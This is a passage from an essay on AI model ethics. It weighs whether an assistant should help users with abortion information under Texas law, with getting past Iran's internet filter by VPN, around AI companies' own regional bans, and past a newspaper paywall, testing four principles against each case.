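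International human rights law partly answers the question. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states may regulate abortion, but must allow safe access if the pregnancy endangers the woman's life or health, or would cause her substantial pain or suffering, most notably after rape or where the foetus can't survive. The Texas ban has no exception for rape. The human-rights principle would therefore support helping some women in Texas, but it's unclear whether it would support helping a healthy woman who doesn't want a child. The Committee's reading isn't binding, and many American opponents of abortion reject it.

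Under the foreign-law principle, the company first has to decide what counts as its home. California protects doctors who send abortion pills, and Texas sues them. If home means California, the assistant may help. If it means the United States, the federal position depends on court cases and on who is president. Texas law is also hardly foreign to a company with offices and millions of customers there. Marshall's sentence about penal laws is relevant here too, because American courts have long held that one state need not enforce another's penal laws. The Constitution normally makes states honour each other's civil judgments, however, so New York and Texas have a reason to argue over whether the order against Carpenter is penal or civil.

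None of the four principles therefore lets a company help or refuse this woman without taking a side in the dispute over abortion or adopting some government's. Its assistant can still do some things that most people on both sides would accept. If she has already taken the pills and is bleeding heavily, it should tell her to get medical care at once. It can also state accurately what Texas law forbids and whom the law punishes, and that abortion is legal in other states. Telling her that doctors in shield states post pills to Texas is more contentious. She could find this in any newspaper, but someone who regards abortion as killing would reasonably call telling her a form of help.

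A request for information about abortion pills can be separate from a request for the pills. In 2023 a Texas legislator introduced a bill that would have made internet providers block websites that help people get the pills, but it failed. If a later bill passed, a woman in Dallas might ask for a VPN to read those sites, and her request would look much more like the one from Tehran. A company with no view on abortion could still think that adults should be able to read about it.

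### The companies' own borders

As of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its assistant in China, Iran or Russia. Anthropic forbids people to use its products from regions it doesn't support or to help anyone else do so. A separate rule forbids reselling Claude or relaying access to it without permission. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend the accounts of people who use its services from countries it doesn't support.

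If the student in Tehran is using ChatGPT or Claude, she has therefore probably broken the maker's rules before she asks anything, and she may have used a VPN to do it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says users "can always access a transparent experience" through its consumer products, but she can do so only by ignoring the company's own geographic restrictions. The exception is easier to justify in countries that filter the internet and that the companies do serve. In 2025 these included Egypt, where it is an offence to reach blocked sites through a VPN, and Turkey, where the regulator has internet providers block VPN companies' websites, according to Gray.

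Anthropic gave its fullest reasons in September 2025, when it extended the exclusion to companies controlled from places such as China, wherever they operate. It argued that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude to strengthen rival models or military projects. OpenAI has explained less. American sanctions are an obvious reason for both companies to stay out of Iran, although their exception for communications tools may cover some of what a chatbot does. In China, a foreign company would also have to accept the state's rules on its model's output.

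An assistant may explain how to get around Iran's internet blocks while the company that made it forbids people to get around its own regional blocks. This looks hypocritical, and the company needs a better justification than that it dislikes Iran's blocks and chose the regional ones itself.

#### Contract, security and ownership

One possible answer is that the student accepted the company's terms when she opened an account, whereas nobody asked her to accept the decree. But people seldom read such terms, and a promise to a company can't bind someone who hasn't made it. If a friend in Tehran with no account asked her how to get one, her contract would forbid her to help, but it wouldn't determine what he owes the company.

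National security is a much better reason for excluding a Chinese military contractor than for excluding a student. The company may reply that it can't tell them apart, since both can use a VPN and a false name. That argument is reasonable, but Iran's vice-president made a similar one when he complained that VPNs help spies. In both cases, a rule aimed at a few dangerous people also excludes many harmless ones. The consequences differ because a person without Claude can use another assistant, while Iran's filter applies to foreign news as a whole.

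Ownership is the most convincing of the three. The newspaper in London wants the student to read it, and she wants to. Iran's council blocks her even though it owns neither the newspaper nor her phone. When she gets past Anthropic's regional block, however, she is using computers whose owner has refused her access. A bookshop may decline to serve a customer, but nobody else has the right to stop her from entering a shop that would welcome her.

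Even with this reasoning, a company could still be wrong to shut out a whole country. The reasoning also wouldn't have settled the case in Leeds, because a pornography site may be willing to admit the boy, and the law is right to stop it from doing so.

Under the foreign-law principle, the company's block on users in Iran differs from Iran's own censorship, because American law generally lets a company choose its customers and in Iran's case partly requires the exclusion. The two also differ under the unjust-law principle, provided that the owner of a service has a right to decide who uses it and doesn't use that right to do something seriously unjust. The human-rights principle supports the same distinction, because the Covenant protects the student's search for information from interference by states but doesn't entitle her to a particular company's product. Only the low-harm principle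 gives no reason to distinguish the two, because a student in Tehran who asks Claude about her chemistry homework hurts nobody, and neither would a million students doing the same.

#### A newspaper's paywall

The Model Spec has OpenAI's assistant decline to help a user get past a news site's paywall. Like the student, a reader in Ohio who asks for this help wants to read a blocked article. But here the publisher put up the barrier to pay its writers.

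All four principles can distinguish the reader in Ohio from the student. American law protects the newspaper's copyright, and the Covenant allows restrictions that protect other people's rights. Charging for a newspaper isn't unjust. One free article costs the publisher almost nothing, but if every reader got in free, the newspaper might soon close, much as with the train fare.

A harder case arises if the student gets past Iran's filter with a VPN and finds that the article is behind a paywall. She would gladly pay, but sanctions have cut Iranian banks off from the international card networks, so she has no card that the newspaper can accept. Since the publisher loses no sale if she reads the article anyway, the low-harm principle would allow the assistant to help her, even if every Iranian in her position did the same. But the newspaper owns the article and has not agreed to give it away,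 which counts against helping. The assistant could suggest that she ask the newspaper for free access or look for a free foreign news service, such as the BBC's in Persian. If neither worked, the assistant would have to tell her that it couldn't help her get past the paywall, even though it had just explained how to get past the government's filter.
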